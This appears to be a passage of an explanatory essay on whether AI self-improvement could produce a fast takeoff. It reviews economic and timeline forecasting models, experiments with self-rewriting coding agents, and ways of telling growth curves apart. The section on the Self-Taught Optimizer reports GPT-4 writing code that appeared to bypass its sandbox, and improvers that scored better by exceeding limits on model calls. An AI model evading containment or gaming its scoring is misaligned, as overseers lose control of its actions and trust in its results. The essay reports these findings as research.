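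Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that world output can grow by more than 20 per cent a year when AI has automated only 30 per cent of tasks. Growth above 30 per cent a year, their threshold for "explosive", requires automating about 50 to 70 per cent of tasks. A simplified calculation shows why partial automation can raise growth this much. Suppose AI can supply unlimited labour for 30 per cent of tasks, and the people who did them move to the other 70 per cent. With GATE's default assumption about how strongly tasks depend on each other, labour's total contribution rises about 2.5-fold. Spread over five years, that is growth of 20 per cent a year, though capital such as buildings and machines would have to grow as fast for output to match it.

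The default run also predicts growth of 23 per cent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. They tried to moderate the model's predictions by adding three features: companies that capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors who are unsure how much work AI can automate, and workers who can't move to other tasks. With all three, growth is still 12 per cent a year when AI can do 40 per cent of tasks, and explosive growth still arrives around full automation. They didn't add more bottlenecks, partly because doing so until the results looked reasonable would amount to choosing the results themselves.

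The model's estimate of investment is even further from reality. GATE puts the best level of AI investment in 2025 at $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output and 50 times the $500 billion planned for OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project. The figure is so high because full automation could capture much of the roughly $50 trillion a year that the world pays workers, which makes it worth spending heavily to bring automation forward. Allowing for lower returns to companies and for investors' uncertainty reduces the figure only to about 15 per cent of world output. Potlogea and Ho take the gap as some evidence that the world is investing too little, but they can't explain most of the gap, so it is at least as good a reason to doubt the model.

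Epoch AI says that GATE's outputs are conditional forecasts, not its own predictions, and recommends using them for qualitative insights. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the model, called some of its assumptions about costs controversial but valued it as a starting point for argument.

GATE cannot produce a software-only explosion. In the model, software could improve by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grew at absurd rates, such as more than 1,000 per cent a year. Forethought simplifies in the opposite way, by leaving out the economy. The 2026 growth model by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek combines the software and economic feedback loops, so neither has to be chosen in advance, but its results still depend on the strength of each.

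### The AI 2027 timeline model

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI becoming superintelligent in 2027. An accompanying forecasting model estimated when companies would have a "superhuman coder", roughly an AI that does a researcher's coding work 30 times as fast and as cheaply as a person.

One version of the model extrapolates from METR's measurements of time horizons. An AI system's 80 per cent time horizon is the time a person needs for tasks that the system completes 80 per cent of the time. The forecasters started from a horizon of 15 minutes and chose the horizon that a superhuman coder would need. They gave a weight of about 40 per cent each to exponential growth and to a "superexponential" curve in which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before.

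*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by titotal, a blogger and computational physicist, examined the models' code. With a first doubling time of 4.5 months, the doubling times on the superexponential curve add up to 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite before the end of 2029, and the formula gives a meaningless complex number for 2030.

The date when the time horizon becomes infinite depends only on the first doubling time and the 10 per cent reduction, not on the starting horizon. If the AI of 2025 had managed only tasks lasting 15 nanoseconds, it would have needed about 36 extra doublings to reach 15 minutes. On this curve, those doublings would take 44 months, and going from 15 minutes to infinity would take one more month. When a reader ran the full simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the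 middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

titotal accepted that a curve with this property might be a fair approximation over a short period. The complaint was that the forecasters had given little evidence for this particular curve and had put no uncertainty on the 10 per cent, one of the most influential numbers in the model. Recent acceleration in the data is weak support for it, since many other curves also accelerate. One of the forecasters' arguments even pointed the wrong way. They noted that companies now release models sooner after training them, but this makes progress look faster than it is. Eli Lifland, who worked on the model, agreed to remove that argument. According to *The practical value of flawed models*, titotal also found that the curve the team showed to the public was not the one in its simulations. That post praises the detail of the critique but considers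 titotal too confident about its philosophical conclusions.

In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the forecasters admitted "important limitations and a few outright errors". With Lifland's parameters, correcting the problems that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had raised moved the median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. The forecasters still disagreed with most of the criticisms and did not accept that the model was bad. They argued that combining a model with intuition gives a better forecast than intuition alone. That is a reasonable defence of modelling, but a correction of more than two years is large for a forecast whose original median was about two years away.

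### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) rebuilds the group's earlier model and divides the path to superintelligence into three stages. In the first, AI automates coding, and the predicted date for this still depends on extrapolating METR's time horizons. In the second, AI improves at "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions and learning from experiments, until it matches the best human researchers. In the third, AI does all the research and improves until it approaches the limits of intelligence.

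Research taste matters because computing power is scarce. Once AI writes all the code, extra coders mostly wait for experiments to finish, but better taste makes each experiment more valuable. In the model, taste alone could keep progress accelerating if AI's taste improves faster with each advance than new ideas become harder to find.

If taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of research speed would take 20 per cent longer than the last in the median case, though successive doublings would get faster in 38 per cent of runs. Progress can still be quick even when doublings slow down in this way, because computing power also keeps growing in the model. With Lifland's parameters, there is a 26 per cent chance that superintelligence follows within a year of automated coding, and a 43 per cent chance within three years.

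With median parameters, the new model reaches a superhuman coder in December 2031, compared with January 2027 in the superexponential version of the old model. About two years of the change, the largest part, comes from assuming that AI speeds up research less before it can automate coding. The old model unintentionally left out the rising difficulty of research, so if AI doubled the pace of research, software would keep growing twice as fast forever. New parameter estimates, slower growth in staff and computing power, and the need for experiments each add about a year. AI Futures Project says these improvements changed its forecast more than new evidence about AI did.

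The forecast still relies heavily on the curve for time horizons. The argument for acceleration is that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, so the horizon must become infinite at some point. Daniel Kokotajlo, another member of the team, found that switching from the superexponential to an exponential curve moved the forecast for automated coding back five years, to 2034. If horizons keep doubling about every four months, as they had recently, even an exponential curve gives 2030. He thought the recent pace might come from a rapid increase in one type of training, which companies could not keep up for long.

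The forecasters adjust the model's results before adopting them. Lifland moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. His earlier adjustment for unknown mistakes had turned out to be right. The real uncertainty is therefore probably wider than the model's spread of dates.

### A model with eight parameters

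The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and Thomas Kwa of METR was concerned that one of them dominates. That parameter controls how fast time-horizon doublings get easier, and changing it can move the predicted date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049, as he explains in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). He built a replacement with eight parameters that doesn't use time horizons.

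In Kwa's model, AI can do a fraction f of research tasks, and people do the rest. AI finishes its tasks so quickly that they never delay the research. If f is 0.5, people have twice as much time for each remaining task, and if f is 0.99, they have 100 times as much. As effective compute grows, f follows an S-shaped curve, with further gains becoming steadily harder as it approaches 1, which it never reaches. With Kwa's range of values, going from 50 to 99 per cent automation takes between a thousand and 240 million times as much effective compute.

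The median run passes 99 per cent automation in 2032. By 2035, most runs produce 300 to 3,000 times today's research output. Kwa made several conservative choices, such as giving research taste no separate role. He concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalled or people deliberately slowed it.

Automation contributes less to these figures than the headline suggests. With mid-range values, making human labour 100 times as effective raises research output only about 2.6-fold, because labour has much less weight than computing power. Most of the growth comes from the assumption that computing power will increase 2.6-fold every year until 2029 and more slowly after that. If investment in data centres fell sharply, the dates would move later even if AI were excellent at research.

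Among the sampled parameters, the dates are most sensitive to how quickly ideas get harder to find and how much effective compute each step of automation takes. Moving either one close to its pessimistic extreme delays 99 per cent automation by a few years. The date falls after 2036 only when both values are pessimistic.

The complex and the simple model give similar dates, which shows that the result doesn't come from the complex model's extra parts. METR presents this agreement as a sign that the conclusions are robust, but it is much weaker evidence than agreement between models with independent data would be. Kwa took several of his ranges from other forecasting models and from conversations with people in the field, so the two forecasts share many of the same guesses.

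### Comparing the models with events

A model that predicts the automation of research is hard to test on past data. Kwa would have liked to run his model on data from before 2026, but AI did so little research before 2025 that there would be almost nothing to compare its predictions with.

At least the inputs to older forecasts can be checked against later data. Davidson's 2023 takeoff model, with his own settings, predicted artificial general intelligence in 2040. According to AI Futures Project, computing power and algorithms have since advanced faster than the model assumed, and the same equations with three more years of data give dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s, roughly a decade earlier.

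The AI 2027 model made the opposite error in at least one respect. By December 2025, 80 per cent time horizons had grown more slowly than its median parameters predicted, and this shortfall accounted for about seven months of the five-year change in the forecast. The team noted that Claude Opus 4.5 had done well on the easier 50 per cent standard, so the size of the shortfall depends on which horizon one uses.

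The most direct measure of automation is uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies researchers' productivity. Kwa assumed an uplift of between 1.33 and 2 in January 2026, which corresponds to AI doing 25 to 50 per cent of research tasks. Later that year, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain, which would correspond to 75 per cent, but they estimated the gain themselves and it is probably too high.

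Kokotajlo would rather base forecasts on careful uplift studies repeated every six months than on time horizons, but no such series existed when he wrote. He also worried that METR would have to stop measuring horizons by 2027, because longer tasks are more expensive to create and to have people complete for comparison. Forecasters might then be unable to tell whether the horizon was accelerating towards infinity or still growing exponentially at a steady rate.

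## What real self-rewriting programs have done

Since 2023, several research teams have built programs that rewrite their own code, and have recorded how well each version performs. The resulting curves are short, but they come from real software. Nearly all these programs have the same basic design. A language model does the thinking, and ordinary code around it supplies the prompts, the tools and the order of work. Researchers call this code the harness or scaffold. The model can edit it like any other code, so a typical trip round the loop has four steps:

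1. The program reads its own code, and often the records of tasks it failed.
2. The language model proposes a change, and the program writes it into a copy of itself.
3. The copy attempts a set of test tasks.
4. If it does well enough, it becomes a candidate for further changes.

The loop needs very little special machinery. *Meta-Harness* describes one in which a general-purpose coding agent works from folders of earlier code, scores and transcripts, and decides what to look at.

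### The Self-Taught Optimizer

In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) began with a short "improver" program that prompts a language model for several better versions of a piece of code and returns the version with the highest score. They then gave the improver its own code to improve. They scored each improver by the average quality of the solutions it produced for a separate task, finding a hidden rule in noisy strings of binary digits.

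With GPT-4 as the model, the original improver scored about 61 per cent, and the average score over five runs rose during the first one to three rounds. Zelikman and colleagues then tested an improver from the fourth round on five new tasks. It beat the original on all of them, by margins ranging from 1.5 percentage points on an assignment problem to 54 on a logic problem. GPT-4 proposed several standard search methods, such as keeping a few of the best attempts and developing each one further.

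Weaker models made the improver worse. With GPT-3.5, only 3 of 25 runs brought a gain of at least 3 per cent, and average performance fell. Some runs ended with an improver that returned its input unchanged. When applied to itself, such an improver returns the same program, so the run stagnates. The loop was the same for stronger and weaker models, so whether capability rose or fell depended on the model.

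Some apparent gains were false. A flaw in the scoring code once gave a solution an accuracy of over 1,000 per cent. When the researchers did not enforce the limits on model calls, improvers that exceeded them scored better, and the loop selected them. GPT-4 wrote code that appeared to bypass the sandbox, a barrier that restricts what a program can do, in 0.42 per cent of 10,000 trial improvements, and a warning did not reduce the rate.

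### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied the loop to a complete coding agent. The first agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Each iteration produced one new agent. Over 80 iterations, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems to fix in open-source Python projects, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

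The system keeps every agent that can still edit code, and is more likely to pick a parent that has a high score and few working children. With the settings Zhang and colleagues used, an agent that scores 50 per cent is about ten times as likely to be the next parent as one that scores 20 per cent, if neither has children. If the higher-scoring agent has nine working children and the other still has none, they are almost equally likely to be picked.

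The researchers also ran versions of the system with one part removed or changed. The Polyglot benchmark consists of programming exercises in several languages. These scores come from a subset of 50 exercises.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always changes the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
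| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Like the populations in Avida, the system can make progress through worse designs. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, from iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents.

Any record of the best score so far rises in steps, so the stepwise capability curve is little evidence about the growth regime. The score also can't exceed 100 per cent, so the curve couldn't run away on this scale even if the agents were improving explosively. There was some clustering of the kind that Kolodny and colleagues simulated, since one agent in the archive led to a burst of further innovations.

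Part of the gain came from selecting agents that had scored well by luck. When Zhang and colleagues tested the best Polyglot agent on the full benchmark, it scored 30.7 per cent, compared with 38.0 on the subset, while the starting agent scored 14.2, compared with 14.0. The gain shrank from 24 percentage points to 16.5, which is still substantial. Three runs on the subset gave similar final scores.

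The better agents may also have used more computing power. One of the system's improvements was to attempt each task several times and have a model choose the best attempt. This raises the score but doesn't necessarily make the agent a more efficient researcher.

Most of the budget went to testing. About 41 of the 80 new agents could still edit code, and testing each of them on 60 tasks cost about $350, or roughly $14,000 in all, not counting the longer tests for the leading agents. With two agents in progress at a time, each pass through the loop took about eight hours on average. The test set did not shrink as the agents improved, so this loop had something close to the fixed testing delay in Luuk's simulation.

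### Judging a version by its descendants

Wang and colleagues posted their paper on the Huxley-Gödel Machine in October 2025. It addresses the problem that an agent's benchmark score only weakly predicts how good its descendants will be. The system judges an agent by its "clade", the biologists' term for an ancestor and all its descendants. The agent's score is the share of all tests attempted by members of the clade that they passed.

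Suppose agent A passes 20 of 50 tests, and its two descendants pass 30 and 35. A's clade scores 85/150, or 57 per cent. Agent B passes 25 tests, but its two descendants pass only 22 and 18, so its clade scores 43 per cent. A system that compared only the agents' own scores would choose B as a parent, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually choose A. It draws a random value for each agent from a range that narrows as test results accumulate, then modifies the agent with the highest value, so a clade with few results can still be chosen.

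The system also decides at each step whether to create an agent or run one more test on an existing one. Unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine, it can stop testing a poor agent early. Its rule for creating agents keeps their number near the number of tests raised to the power 0.6. This gives about 55 agents after 800 tests and 220 after 8,000, so the number of agents grows only about fourfold when the number of tests grows tenfold.

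Wang and colleagues compared it with the Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA, an earlier self-editing agent that always builds on its best version. Each had a budget of 800 tests, and the experiments cost about $5,000 altogether.

| System | 60 SWE-bench tasks | Polyglot | CPU-hours, SWE-bench | CPU-hours, Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | 20.3% | – | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | 25.4% | did not finish | 572 |
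| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1,231 | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 30.5% | 517 | 347 |

The saving in time is much clearer than the difference in quality. The Huxley-Gödel Machine solved two more of the 60 SWE-bench tasks than the Darwin Gödel Machine, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

A longer run, with all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and 8,000 tests, raised the score from 53.2 to 61.4 per cent with GPT-5 mini. On tasks from a related benchmark that the search had never used, the best agent scored 40.1 per cent, compared with 34.8 for its ancestor, so most of the improvement carried over. The 8.2-point gain on SWE-bench Verified was about half the gain in the shorter run, despite ten times as many tests. This is consistent with improvements becoming harder to find, but the longer run also started from a different and stronger agent.

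The clade score partly solves the problem of judging which version is better. When agents with more test results were given more weight, its correlation with the later success of an agent's descendants was 0.78 on the SWE-bench tasks and 0.63 on Polyglot. The measures in the two older systems reached at most 0.44. Like the score in Wang's 2018 model, the clade score depends on where a line of successors leads, but it estimates this from a sample and doesn't require knowing the target's location.

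This estimate requires creating and testing descendants, however. A new agent has none, so at first the system has only that agent's own test results. A line that needs many generations to produce good agents can score poorly for a long time. The clade score is also an average, so one outstanding descendant can be hidden by many bad ones, although the system reduces this problem by testing promising agents more often. The score measures success only on the benchmark, so if the benchmark rewards the wrong skill, the system will find agents whose descendants are very good at that skill.

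Wang and colleagues prove that perfect knowledge of a clade's value would be enough to reproduce the decisions of the original, proof-based Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent matters and that every change uses the same amount of resources. It doesn't show how close the estimate comes to perfect knowledge.

### Whether better versions improve faster

A rising score doesn't prove that the improvement is recursive. Zhang and colleagues assume that a better coder is also better at improving itself, because editing an agent is a coding task.

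The best test of recursion in "Darwin Gödel Machine" is its comparison with a fixed editor. When the starting agent made every change, the SWE-bench score rose from 20 to 39 per cent, and gains tapered off early. When each agent edited itself, the score reached 50 per cent. So about 19 of the 30 points gained did not require recursion. The other 11 may come from better editors, but the full run also cost more than twice as much as the comparison run, and each ran only once on SWE-bench.

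*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a more direct experiment, which it calls an "ignition test". An "outer" agent edits an "inner" agent. After 50 steps of improvement, the researchers put the improved agent in the outer role and compared it with the original human-designed one by having each improve the same inner agent over another 50 steps.

The improved agent got close to its final score after about 20 steps, and the original after about 40. With only three runs of each, the researchers consider the result inconclusive and say only that the improved agent was not obviously worse at the job. Even a real twofold speed-up would not by itself mean runaway growth, because both agents' scores seem to have levelled off within the 50 steps, and an agent can level off sooner without reaching a higher score.

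People also supply much of each loop. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent could not alter the archive, the choice of parents or the tests. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, read the records of failed tasks and suggested what to change, using a prompt the researchers had written. *Hyperagents* removes some of these limits by letting the agent edit the procedure that generates its changes. This makes the loop more recursive in design, but finding out whether gains then speed up requires a comparison like the ignition test.

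### Changing the harness and changing the model

In all the systems so far, the language model stays the same and only the harness changes, so there may be some tasks they remain unable to do. Suppose a model solves a task in 10 per cent of attempts, and the harness can recognise a correct solution. A harness that allows 20 attempts will succeed 88 per cent of the time. If the model never produces a correct solution, more attempts won't help, but adding a new tool or dividing the task into easier parts might.

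*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) gives a theoretical version of this limit. It treats the model, the test feedback and the computing environment as fixed resources. A fixed program with the same resources could simulate the entire process of self-editing, including changes to the editor, so self-editing can't make a task solvable if it was impossible in principle before. The limit still allows enormous gains in speed and reliability, which matter most in practice.

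A fixed model also doesn't show that progress will soon level off. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* points out that an auditor must list what is in the harness before checking whether the set of possible harnesses is fixed. That is hard when an agent can write new tools during a task, as Live-SWE-Agent does, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026).

The experiments suggest that harness and model depend on each other, because a newer model raised the score only when paired with an improved harness. The starting agent of the Darwin Gödel Machine scored 20.0 per cent on SWE-bench with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 19.0 per cent with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The evolved agent scored 50.0 per cent with the older model and 59.5 per cent with the newer one.

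On Polyglot, the evolved harness more than doubled the score of o3-mini, the model it evolved with, but barely helped two other models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose only from 32.0 to 33.3 per cent, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 35.6 to 36.8. Zhang and colleagues count this as evidence that the gains generalise, but it seems more likely that much of the harness made up for weaknesses of o3-mini that the other two models didn't share.

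Switching to a better model can also raise an agent's score more than a long search does. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's search, which used 8,000 tests, raised the score of an agent running on GPT-5 mini from 44.0 to 49.0 per cent on SWE-bench Lite. Replacing GPT-5 mini with GPT-5 in the finished agent then raised the score to 57.3 per cent. If a self-improvement loop can't change its model, gains from better models have to come from outside the loop.

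### Models trained on their own output

A program can change its model by training it on the model's own text. Zelikman and colleagues describe two early methods, both from 2022. In the first, STaR, a model writes out its reasoning on a set of problems, the researchers discard reasoning that led to wrong answers, and the model trains on the rest. In the second, by Huang and colleagues, the model answers each question several times and trains on its most common answer, so nobody needs to know the correct one.

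How much either method can improve a model depends on its filter. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 60 per cent of attempts. The majority of five independent attempts is right 68 per cent of the time, so training on the majority should help. If the model is right in only 40 per cent of attempts, the majority is right 32 per cent of the time, and training reinforces the error. Once the model gives the same answer every time, right or wrong, voting provides no new information to train on.

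Known answers prevent the model from reinforcing its errors, but they don't supply reasoning for problems that it never solves. The model then keeps improving only if training on easier problems enables it to solve harder ones. Improvement also levels off because text from earlier models has less variety.

*RSI-Env* (2026) combines this kind of training with changes to the harness. Its agent first scored 82 per cent on SimpleQA, a benchmark of factual questions, and reached 85 after editing its harness. The updated agent then wrote 48 training examples, trained a new version of its model on them, and reached 88.

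This is recursion in the plain sense, since the improved system made the next improvement. But two gains of 3 points are consistent with almost any growth regime. Forty-eight examples can't contain many facts, so the training probably changed how the model answers more than the information it stores. Some other abilities got worse while the target score rose. When stronger outside models made the changes instead, the results weren't consistently better.

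### Loops that stalled early

*Self-Improving Harness Is an Experiment Design Problem* reports that an AI agent could propose a useful one-time change to a harness, but that making such changes build on each other without human supervision was hard. It is the full write-up of a Reddit post by the user Megadragon9, *What 1000+ Harness Experiments Taught Me About Self-Improving Agents*. PulseAugur, a news aggregator with AI-generated summaries, links to the post. One account that circulated in 2026 made a stronger claim, that more than 1,000 runs of a self-improving agent had stalled after a single pass. The thousand experiments seem to be tests within one project, not a thousand separate attempts at continuous self-improvement.

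The author blames the difficulty mostly on experimental design. Early experiments used 4 or 5 tasks from Terminal Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, and later ones used 12 to 14 with repeated runs. With 5 tasks, one lucky success raises the score by 20 points. If results are independent and about half the tasks succeed, each version needs roughly 800 attempts before a true gain of 5 points is twice the typical random error. A loop with a dozen tasks might therefore stall because it can't detect small improvements, even if the model keeps proposing them.

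Other work from 2026 points to real limits as well as poor measurement. *Dalek* (2026) cites a study that gave every method the same feedback and computing budget. In that study, automatic changes to the harness did not consistently beat simply spending more computation on each task, and they carried over poorly to new tasks. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), which reviews similar work, also reports only partial transfer.

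Reliable checks matter too. In a comparison from *Work Agents* (2026), a loop with no tests to run ended up choosing its initial harness and scored lower. Similarly, the improver in some runs of the Self-Taught Optimizer returned its input unchanged, although the problem in those runs was the model rather than the judge.

Larger searches can keep going for longer, though few of their experiments succeed. *Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an AI agent that edited the training code of nanochat, a small language model. The agent ran about 700 experiments and found about 20 changes that transferred. Together, these changes cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by 11 per cent, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. The company Prime Intellect extended the loop to 10,000 trials and beat the human baseline. Because the agent was improving another model, its findings did not make it a better researcher.

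### Lambert's "lossy self-improvement"

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains language models, thinks such results are typical of what AI companies will see. In *Lossy self-improvement*, he accepts that AI systems are becoming central to their own development. He denies that this will lead to a fast takeoff, and expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight. In his view, a takeoff needs a loop that is closed, that amplifies itself and that doesn't lose efficiency as it runs. He gives three reasons to doubt this:

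- AI agents are good at improving one measurable quantity, such as a model's error on a test set. Building a leading model means balancing many goals at once, and a lower error doesn't guarantee a more useful model.
- Adding agents brings diminishing returns, because they are similar to each other and depend on a few people's judgement and on time to run experiments.
- People decide who gets billions of dollars' worth of computing power. Lambert regards this as a lasting source of friction but not a large one.

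He illustrates the second point with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that limits how much parallel workers can speed up a task when only part of it can be divided among them. If 90 per cent of a research project can be split up, four agents make it 3.1 times as fast, 40 agents 8.2 times and 400 agents 9.8 times. No number of agents can make it more than 10 times as fast.

The experiments support the first point best. The loops work on tasks with automatic scores, and their gains often shrink on other tasks or with other models. The experiments are less relevant to the other two points, because they involve single programs and small budgets, not the organisation of a large company.

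The best reply is that a loop can lose much of each gain and still amplify itself. In Burtsev's example, half of every gain was lost before it fed back into research, and the reproduction number was still 2. Lambert lists sources of loss but doesn't estimate their size, so his argument doesn't establish whether the loop amplifies itself. Amdahl's limit can also rise. If better AI halved the time for the part of the project that can't be split, the maximum speed-up would double from 10 to 20.

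Lambert would probably answer that this part is mostly human judgement, which he expects AI to acquire slowly. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated that past feedback was too weak to sustain itself, which supports his view, but his forecast is about the next few years.

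## Telling growth regimes apart in data

Lambert's forecast of roughly linear progress and forecasts of a fast takeoff can both fit the data so far. A simulated curve that matches past AI progress is weak evidence for the rule behind it, because different rules produce similar curves over short periods. The same progress can also look linear, exponential or infinite, depending on the scale.

### Early curves look alike

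In the earlier example with k = 0.1, the hyperbolic curve with r = 1.5 is only 8 per cent above the exponential at t = 5, although it becomes infinite at t = 20.

In practice, the two are even harder to separate than this 8 per cent gap suggests, because researchers have to estimate k from the same data. An exponential with k = 0.115 and a slightly lower start stays within about 1 per cent of the hyperbolic curve up to t = 5, but at t = 19 it predicts about 9, when the hyperbolic curve is at 400. Even when fitted to data up to t = 10, halfway to the singularity, the best exponential is never more than about 6 per cent off.

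Measurements of AI are much less precise than that. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, as about 12 hours for the best public models of early 2026, with a range from 5 to 61 hours. That range spans 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at the recent pace. Reviewers also judged at least 16 per cent of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate, so the long end of the curve is probably too high.

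A longer record would distinguish these two curves but, as Ord points out, couldn't show whether a singularity is coming. Suppose one system starts at A = 1 and follows dA/dt = 0.1A forever. Another starts at the same level and follows the same rule until A reaches 1,000, then switches to a power law with r = 1.5, with the same growth speed at the moment of the switch. For the first 69 units of time, the two systems produce identical data. Twenty units after the switch, the first is at about 7,400 and the second is infinite.

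If speed rises more than proportionally with capability over some range, Ord counts that as limited evidence for an explosion. He would also look at whether speed is becoming more responsive to capability and how far the generation time could fall. His models behave very differently on either side of a borderline, so a rough measurement near a borderline is little help in predicting later growth.

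### The scale can change the regime

Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, the standard player rating. But Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, which gives the odds of beating a particular opponent. Gaining 400 Elo points multiplies those odds by ten. A program that gains 50 points a year therefore improves linearly in Elo, while its odds improve exponentially, by about 33 per cent a year. The claim that chess AI has improved "only linearly" depends on the choice of scale, and Ord thinks it is unclear which scale is better.

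Taking a logarithm can make super-exponential growth look slower, but it can't remove a singularity. The natural logarithm of the hyperbolic curve above is only 1.4 at t = 10, 2.8 at t = 15 and 6.0 at t = 19, but it still becomes infinite at t = 20.

A change of scale can create or remove a singularity if one of the scales has a maximum. Ord's example compares a system's reliability with the average time between its failures. Suppose an AI system fails at 10 per cent of its tasks, and the failure rate drops by 1 percentage point a month. Its reliability rises in a straight line from 90 to 100 per cent over ten months. The average number of tasks per failure starts at 10 and reaches 20 after five months, 100 after nine and infinity after ten. This curve is exactly hyperbolic, with r = 2, but at the singularity the system only stops making mistakes on these tasks. Ord calls this a "coordinate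 singularity", the physicists' term for an infinity that comes from the way they measure something.

He thinks METR's time horizon is somewhat similar. An infinite horizon would mean that a system could reliably complete tasks like the benchmark's, however long they were. The system might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, and another system might solve harder tasks with less computing power. Even if the AI Futures Project is right that the horizon must eventually become infinite, an infinite horizon would not necessarily mean an intelligence explosion.

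### Two scales for the same models

METR's time horizon grows roughly exponentially, while the Epoch Capabilities Index rises roughly linearly. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), GPT-4 has a horizon of 3.5 minutes and GPT-5 has one of 214 minutes. They score 125.8 and 150 on Epoch's index. The 24-point increase therefore corresponds to almost six doublings of the horizon, or about 4 points per doubling.

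The recent rates agree fairly well with this conversion. A horizon that doubles every four months goes through three doublings a year, or about 12 points, and Epoch reports 14 points a year since September 2024. The index behaves roughly like the logarithm of the horizon, so it rises linearly when the horizon grows exponentially. A simulation with linear growth could therefore match the index, and one with exponential growth could match the horizon, even though both measures describe the same models.

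The conversion also shows how easily extrapolation can go wrong. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, scores 167 on Epoch's index. At 4 points per doubling, its horizon would be about 64 hours. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such extrapolations greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research. Between June and October 2026, the 80 per cent horizon for work inside OpenAI grew much more slowly than METR's trend predicts. Four months is short, and staff may give better models harder jobs, which would hold the figure down. Still, the OpenAI data provide a competing growth curve for the same ability, based on actual work.

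Equal percentage gains in the time horizon can differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analyses results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. It finds that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, but outside that range rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If the difficulty of the tasks AI can do rose at a steady pace, the horizon would grow rapidly between 2 and 30 minutes and more slowly afterwards. Someone could mistake that burst for a change in the pace of research.

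The growth we see in data also depends on the kind of task measured. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in November. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. A count of useful designs would have stayed at zero while the time horizon kept doubling.

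### A jump or a faster pace

Researchers can compare curve shapes by cross-validation, fitting each curve to part of the data and measuring its errors on the rest. Epoch AI did this for four measures of AI progress since 2023. Three of them, including its own index and the logarithm of METR's horizon, showed strong evidence of acceleration compared with a single straight line.

The best fit for those three was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast. The horizon itself would then switch from one exponential to a steeper one, with no further acceleration. But several continuously accelerating curves fit individual measures almost as well, so Epoch could not identify a precise growth rate.

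The same question applies to a study of Anthropic that METR published in November 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured on the company's own benchmark index. The 95 per cent confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and METR's wider range, which allows for other uncertainties, was 1.3 to 3.

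If an index used to gain 15 points a year and gained 28.5 in the latest year, at least three growth regimes would fit that result.

| Explanation | Gain after one year | Gain after two years |
|---|---|---|
| One-off jump of 13.5 points, then the old pace | 28.5 | 43.5 |
| Permanently faster pace | 28.5 | 57 |
| Pace that rises 1.9-fold every year | 28.5 | 83 |

Measurements taken during the year would help tell growth regimes apart, but only if they were precise and frequent enough. In the Anthropic data, the answer also depends on which models are included. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no other change of pace, could explain the data from the public models alone. That explanation no longer works when Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

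METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, but described that share as very uncertain. Even if it is right, AI contributes 0.72 of the old pace (80 per cent of the extra 0.9), or about 38 per cent of the present pace, which doesn't show that the loop sustains itself. METR also warned that the index covers easily checked tasks and that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow. Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

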